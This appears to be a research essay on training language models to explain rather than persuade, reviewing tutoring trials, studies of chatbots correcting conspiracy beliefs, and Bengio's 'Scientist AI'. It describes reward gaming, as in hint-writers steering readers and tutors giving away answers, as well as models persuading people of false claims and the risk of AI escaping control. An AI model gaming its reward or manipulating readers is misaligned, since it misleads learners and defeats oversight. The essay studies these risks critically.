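The finished model wrote sentences such as "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". When human readers used its paragraphs to answer trivia questions, their confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did with a model trained only to be factual, and they got at least as many answers right. With simulated readers, the match also improved on science questions and biographies, which weren't part of the training. However, the human readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the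 experiment doesn't show how the paragraphs would work for someone who disagreed with them.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's decisions instead of an artificial reader's forecasts. Participants decided whether a person or an AI had written a short passage. A model gave them hints that began "Look for..." but didn't give a verdict. At first the hints were almost useless because they tended to list signs of human writing even when an AI had written the passage. People judged 51.3 percent of passages correctly.

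Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 of these decisions and trained a small model to predict them from the passage and the hints. They then rewarded the hint-writer according to the predicted chance that a person would decide correctly. In a new randomized experiment, people given the improved hints judged 63.8 percent of passages correctly, at least 8 percentage points more than with any alternative, including a hint-writer trained on human preferences. Another alternative used the same method but replaced the human decisions with those of a language model simulating a person. It did much worse, which is a reason for caution about training tutors on simulated students.

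A model rewarded for readers' accuracy can also take a shortcut by steering them to the right answer without teaching them how to find it. If a hint-writer concludes that an AI wrote a passage, it could point out only the features that suggest an AI, and readers would do well as long as it was right. This persuades readers of the truth, but the reward doesn't measure whether they could judge the next passage without hints. Band and colleagues' reward has the same problem, because readers can forecast well by copying the model's percentages.

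### What real learners can do later

The best check on all these rewards is to teach real people and test them afterwards without the AI. Several recent trials did something close to this, but they measured existing systems and didn't use the test scores to train a tutor.

The LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi ran an exploratory randomized trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM drafted messages in mathematics lessons, and expert tutors checked each one and edited it where needed before sending it. They left 76 percent of the drafts unchanged or altered only a character or two. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those with human tutors on every outcome the team measured. Because tutors checked every message, the trial is weaker evidence about an AI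 tutor working alone.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Students improved by equivalent amounts with AI and human tutors. The AI tutors never saw the final test and were told not to speculate about what was in it, because a tutor that knew the questions could teach the answers.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of the AI tutor Medly with pupils preparing for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Those assigned to the tutor scored 13.95 marks on average and those who revised as usual scored 11.39, an effect size of 0.33. But 31 percent of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the tutored group, which may have biased the result.

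*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tested students after a single study session and again a week later. Students without AI improved by about one standard deviation over the session, and those with access to AI improved by roughly a quarter more. A smaller advantage remained after a week. Students with access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated their scores that day. AI raised students' test scores but didn't change how much they thought they knew, so a developer who relied on students' own reports would have missed the benefit.

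*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied records from a mathematics learning system from 2020 to 2025. When AI could easily solve the practice problems, students spent less time on them and later remembered less in supervised tests without AI. The researchers didn't randomly assign access to AI, so something else that changed over those years may have contributed. But we should expect this result if students used chatbots to get the answer, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' simulated student did with its unpenalized tutor.

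### Which proxy comes closest?

Approval and felt understanding are the measures most likely to end up rewarding persuasion. Both reward a model for the impression it leaves, and a reader who can't check the facts may get the same impression from a good argument for a wrong answer as from a correct explanation. A model trained on either measure can therefore learn to persuade people of its own answer, whether or not it is right.

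Rewarding a model for the accuracy of readers' beliefs is much safer than rewarding it for changing what they believe, because the model loses reward when it convinces people of something false. But it can still persuade them of true things without helping them understand why they are true. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, but it isn't enough for a student.

A tutor rewarded for a student's success can fail in a different way, by giving away answers. It is then doing the student's work rather than persuading them of anything. Much of this failure comes from testing the student on the same problem they just discussed. If the test used a new problem, giving away the old answer would earn no reward, and the tutor would have to teach something that carries over. It might still teach a formula by rote, so the test would also need questions about why the method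 works and what would happen if the problem were different.

A later test on new problems, without the AI, therefore comes closest to the understanding objective, but it is also the slowest and most expensive measure to use as a reward. Shu and colleagues' method suggests a compromise, which is to train a model to predict real learners' test scores and use its predictions as the reward. The model would need to predict better than theirs did. Given two sets of hints for the same passage, theirs picked the one that had helped people more only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A tutor trained against such a weak predictor could easily find explanations that score well but teach little.

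## What a model trained only for comprehension would lose

Suppose a developer could afford to test real readers on new problems days later, without the AI, and rewarded a model only for their results. The model would never be rewarded for convincing someone. People sometimes need convincing, so this is a drawback, even though such a teacher sounds safe.

During a power cut, for example, someone plans to run a petrol generator in the garage and thinks an open door will make it safe. Carbon monoxide from the engine can still build up to a deadly level. The gas has no smell, and it takes the place of oxygen in the blood. They could learn all this, answer every question about it correctly, and still start the generator there because they think official warnings exaggerate.

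### Three ways to train such a model

A developer who wanted a model that explains without persuading could do at least three different things:

- Comprehension reward: take an ordinary language model and reward its explanations only for how well readers do on a test of understanding.
- Combined reward: also reward the model when readers' confidence ends up close to what the evidence supports.
- Filtered data: remove persuasive writing, such as adverts and campaign speeches, from the text the model first learns from.

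The two rewards change what a model tends to write, while the filter changes what it is trained on. A model given the comprehension reward has still been trained on a vast number of adverts and could probably write one if asked. The filter may remove every advert from a model's training data, but a developer could still later reward that model for changing people's beliefs.

It is also hard to say what the filter should remove. Darwin called *On the Origin of Species* "one long argument", and Sinatra and Broughton describe refutation texts as persuasive. Filtering out everything written to convince someone would remove both, but filtering out only slogans and sales talk would leave most persuasion in place.

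Nobody seems to have trained a language model in any of these three ways. The closest attempts, such as the mathematics tutor rewarded when a simulated student solved problems, started from general-purpose models and never used a human learner's later test score. The losses in the table are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

| Ability | Comprehension reward | Combined reward | Filtered data |
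|---|---|---|---|
| Dislodging a misconception behind a correct answer | Depends on how the test words its questions | Kept | Weakened |
| Correcting a dangerous false belief | Mostly kept, but not rewarded | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Recommending and warning | Weakened | Partly kept | Weakened |
| Motivating | Kept for studying, weakened for other action | Kept for studying, weakened for other action | Weakened |
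| Writing an advocate's case | Possible, but not rewarded | Discouraged | Badly weakened |

### The learner who already knows the right answer

Siegel's physics students can state Newton's first law but still expect an object to go in the direction someone pushes it. Suppose a puck is sliding north and someone taps it toward the east. These students might correctly say that Newton's theory predicts the puck will move north-east, but some of them might still expect it to actually go east.

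A comprehension test that asks only what the theory predicts would miss this misconception, so training on that test would not reward a model for correcting it. The developer could instead ask where the puck will go. But the better a test is at finding misconceptions behind correct answers, the more it measures belief, so the same change to a test on evolution would lower the score of a student who understands the theory but rejects it.

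This hardly matters for the motion of a puck, because few people have a religious or political reason to reject Newton. The developer can ask the plain question and lose nothing. On evolution, the developer has to choose between catching the misconception and giving the sceptic full marks. With the combined reward, the developer can do both by asking both questions and scoring them separately.

If filtering removed every refutation text from the training data, the model would have to learn without examples that naming the wrong idea helps. It might learn this if a developer later rewarded it for comprehension, since refutations can improve understanding as well as change beliefs.

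### Does correcting people require persuading them?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) presents the best-known evidence that a model can talk people out of false beliefs. In two studies, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that lasted about eight minutes. The model could see their reasons and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. A control group talked to it about something unrelated.

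Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent. On a 100-point scale, it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. Among participants in the first study, belief had not significantly recovered ten days or two months later.

Those figures come from the original paper, for which the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and its analysis code had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers' corrected data archive, from September 2026, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. It still reports a reduction of about 20 percent that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk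 conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Tailored conversations reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply telling them the claims were incorrect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found that conversations worked about equally well whether the researchers presented the model as an AI or as a human expert. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) reports that 29 percent of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one, but that the conversations didn't reduce certainty in false beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19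 vaccines.

So belief change can be worth having, and a model can produce it. But the 2024 model was trying to persuade, which leaves open whether it needed to try in order to change beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Type of conversation | Participants | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model persuades with evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
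| Model informs rather than persuades | 127 | 11.6 |
| Model persuades, and participants know it will try | 132 | 9.1 |
| Model persuades in what participants think is a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Model persuades in about half as many words | 137 | 13.8 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |

Telling the model to inform people made no detectable difference, but telling it to persuade without evidence removed about two-thirds of the effect. In the conversations without evidence, it relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which a comprehension reward would probably discourage unless they helped people understand.

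This is the best evidence that the comprehension reward would preserve a model's ability to correct false beliefs, but it is weaker than it looks. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so informing could be somewhat less effective than persuading. The informing model was also told to provide relevant facts and counterarguments, so it selected evidence against the participant's theory, which a model explaining the subject to a neutral reader might not do. It was also an ordinary GPT-4 model given different instructions, not a model trained on different rewards.

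A target-belief objective also has a drawback. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with a model made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at judging it for themselves. A delayed comprehension test could measure that skill, so training on the test would reward a model for teaching it.

With some false beliefs, a teacher has little to explain. In the days after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, but *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that short conversations reduced belief in the theories that were forming. A comprehension test would have little to measure in such a case. The combined reward would still be useful because it would favour a model that left readers as unsure as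 the evidence warranted.

### Beliefs that change when people learn how something works

The conversations about conspiracy theories all targeted a belief that someone wanted to change. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), Ranney and Clark studied what happens when people simply learn a mechanism. Almost none of the Americans they asked could explain how global warming works. Sunlight reaches the ground mostly as visible light and warms it. The ground gives off the energy as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so the heat escapes more slowly.

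In several experiments, 2 to 45 minutes of instruction on this mechanism produced lasting gains in people's understanding. Both conservatives and liberals also became more likely to accept that global warming is happening.

This is compatible with Kahan's finding that conservatives with higher science comprehension were less likely to say that humans cause global warming. Kahan compared different people at one moment, while Ranney and Clark taught people a particular mechanism and measured the change. Kahan's high scorers were good at science and reasoning in general, but most of them may never have learned that mechanism. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) supports Ranney and Clark on another divisive subject. Republicans who learned accurate facts about elections became and remained more confident that the 2020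 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud.

Ranney and Clark also found that a few well-chosen statistics raised acceptance of global warming and that misleading statistics lowered it. A comprehension reward would therefore improve readers' beliefs only if the developer's test rewarded a correct account of the subject, because readers can also understand a wrong one.

Explanations may also change more than the belief they are about. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people a rule and a fact, for example that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried. Participants then learned that this person had no trouble concentrating. Giving up either the rule or the fact would have made their beliefs consistent again.

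When 62 people explained the conflict in their own words, 83 percent of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed the rule. For example, people with good ways of coping might still be able to concentrate. Another 60 people received explanations like that one, and 86 percent of their revisions went beyond dropping the fact. In a third experiment, which replaced the general rules with specific cases, people again changed more than they had to. They made an average of 2.1 changes in the simplest problems, where one was enough.

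These experiments suggest that people who accept an explanation often revise a general idea, and so also change what they expect in other cases. Teachers hope for this, but it makes a plausible wrong explanation more harmful than a single wrong fact. The experiments don't show that explanations convince doubters, because the researchers intended participants to accept the new information and, in the second experiment, said that the explanation came from a trustworthy source.

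### Recommending and warning

Someone with a generator needs to be told not to run it in the garage before reading about how carbon monoxide affects the blood. A comprehension reward doesn't favour putting that warning first. If one of ten test questions is about running the generator with the garage doors open, the warning is worth a tenth of the marks wherever it appears, so the model could leave it to the last paragraph.

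The combined reward does better because it scores whether the reader believes the garage is dangerous. But a developer who weights every belief equally would reward a correct belief about the smell of carbon monoxide just as much. To get a proper warning, the developer has to decide which mistakes could kill someone and give those more weight. This takes a judgement about what matters to readers, which neither a test of understanding nor the evidence can provide.

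Recommendations are easier to preserve. "If you want to avoid poisoning, run the generator outdoors and well away from the house" can be true or false, so the combined reward can score it. The model infers from the evidence how to meet a goal the reader supplies. But the filter might remove both warnings and recommendations from the training data, because safety leaflets are written to change what people do.

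Some specialists in communicating evidence think experts should generally inform readers and leave the decision to them. *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) has "inform, not persuade" as its first rule. The other rules are to offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and warn people about misinformation in advance.

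Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested messages written this way in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). People in the UK read either a persuasive or a balanced message, about COVID-19 vaccines in one experiment and nuclear power in the other. Readers trusted the two vaccine messages about equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either one. They trusted the balanced nuclear power message more, but the persuasive one left them more supportive of nuclear power. In both experiments, people who started out neutral or negative about the topic trusted the balanced message more.

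So informing people sometimes changes as many minds as trying to persuade them, and sometimes fewer. Whether the nuclear result counts as a loss depends on how much support the evidence justifies, and reasonable people disagree about that. But the danger of running a generator in a garage isn't contested, so a developer could follow Blastland and colleagues' rule on contested choices and still train a model to be blunt about carbon monoxide.

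### Motivating

Suppose a smoker knows what cigarettes do to the lungs, believes it, and wants to stop. She would already get full marks for both understanding and accuracy, so neither reward would train a model to help her. She may need a plan for the next time a colleague offers her a cigarette.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act and 23.7 for combining all the strategies.

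In the first experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change across the different conversations (0.87), but not with signatures (−0.15). Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Facts seem to matter most to people who are undecided or opposed, whereas supporters mostly need prompting to sign.

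A model that relied on information alone would therefore probably motivate people less, although it isn't clear by how much. The information strategy still produced about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the combined strategy, and in the first experiment it did about as well as other prompts. But the model using it had instructions to get a signature, and a model that only explained nuclear disarmament might never mention the petition.

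Motivation to learn is different, because a pupil who gives up after two problems will do badly on next week's test. Both rewards therefore favour getting her attention, and encouraging her if encouragement works. In a reply published by Temple Law, David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy experiments, said that facts are the best way to change attitudes durably when people are paying attention, and that other methods are needed when they aren't. A comprehension-trained tutor might well learn to start a lesson with a good story, as long as pupils then understood more.

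### Writing one side of the case

People often have good reasons to ask for one-sided writing. A student may have to argue for a lower voting age in a debate, or a charity may need a funding application. The person asking already knows the result will be one-sided.

A model trained with the comprehension reward could probably still write the speech, using what it learned from ordinary text. But its training would favour teaching the student to build the argument herself. That might be better for her education, but it would be of little use to the charity on Thursday night.

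The combined reward discourages advocacy more directly if the developer measures the audience's confidence. A strong speech for one side will usually shift listeners' confidence more than the full evidence would, and the model loses reward for that. It loses less if listeners know they are hearing one side and discount the speech. The developer could also avoid the penalty by scoring only the beliefs of the student who asked for the speech, but then the reward would not account for the speech's effect on her audience.

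Filtering advocacy out of the training data would most damage a model's ability to write and explain persuasive work. A model that had never read a closing speech or an opinion column would have few examples to learn from, and it would be worse at explaining to a pupil, for example, why a famous speech worked. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who want to understand an opposing view must hear it from someone who actually believes it. If Mill was right, the filter would also make the model worse at helping people understand disagreements, which is part of what training for comprehension is meant to achieve.

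### Stafford's defence of persuasive models

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford thinks the models' persuasiveness is good news. Models in the large political experiments persuaded people mainly with facts, which Stafford takes to mean that they persuade in much the same way people do. Stafford compares them to books, which could always contain lies. Over time, whoever has the facts on their side should have the advantage, because readers will stop trusting a source that keeps misleading them.

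Stafford acknowledges the pessimistic alternative, in which each side's models search for convenient facts and make up those they can't find. The argument for optimism depends on people noticing when a model misleads them. But Costello and colleagues found that, in the short run, people's trust in AI rose more when a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for conspiracy theories, often using false claims, than when it argued against them. Their trust might have fallen after they discovered the errors, but only because someone corrected them.

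Other results from the same experiments give Stafford some support. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 percent of people shifted by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. With newer models, hearing the case against a theory made people much less willing to post in favour of it on social media, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post. The truth seems to have an advantage when people change their minds completely or speak in public, even though average belief changed by about the same amount in both directions.

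Stafford's argument defends giving people evidence. A model trained with either the comprehension reward or the combined reward could still do that. It would lose the incentive to choose evidence based on the conclusion it leads people to, but the benefits Stafford describes don't depend on that incentive.

### Would the ability to persuade be gone?

If people are persuaded mostly by evidence, a model that explains well can also persuade well. It may even have an advantage. A tutor teaching someone about carbon monoxide has to work out that the person expects to smell it. A company selling heaters that aren't safe indoors could use the same discovery to reassure customers that they would notice any fumes.

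A model trained for comprehension and one trained to change beliefs use the same knowledge of what a reader misunderstands, and differ only in the rule for using it. That rule can be easy to change. In the UK political experiments, a small Llama model became more persuasive without retraining once a reward model chose among its drafts. Nobody has tried this with a tutor trained for comprehension, but there is no obvious reason it wouldn't work. Someone could also tell the tutor to argue for a conclusion.

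Filtering the training data wouldn't stop the model from persuading either. It would mostly remove examples of rhetoric, and rhetoric without evidence was the weakest method in *Just the Facts*. A filtered model would probably write dull adverts but could still present a misleading selection of facts. To keep a comprehension-trained model from persuading, a developer would also have to control its instructions and any system that chooses between its drafts.

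### Scientist AI

The nearest real design is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry mainly that AI systems that pursue goals in the world could escape human control, so they propose a system without such goals. It would explain the world from observations instead of acting to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

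The Scientist AI design is closer to an accuracy objective than to an understanding objective, because it aims for accuracy in the system's own probabilities, regardless of the reader's beliefs or test scores. A Scientist AI might give the correct probability that a garage will fill with carbon monoxide, along with an explanation that only a chemist could follow. It would have no incentive to find out that the person asking wrongly expects to smell the gas. It would probably be worse than a tutor trained for comprehension at every kind of teaching that depends on the learner.

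A system that tries to explain its data may be an alternative to filtering. It could read a campaign speech as evidence of what a politician wanted voters to believe, without learning to write that way by default. It could also help a pupil analyse the speech, which a model trained on filtered data might struggle to do.

But it wouldn't stop people from using the system to persuade. Someone could write a hundred versions of an advert and ask how likely each one is to convince a customer that a heater is safe indoors. Honest, accurate answers would identify the most convincing version, and the person could then use it, even though the system had no goal regarding the customer's beliefs. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what other systems are about to do. The same forecasts would help there, because a guardrail that can predict which message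 will mislead a customer can block it.
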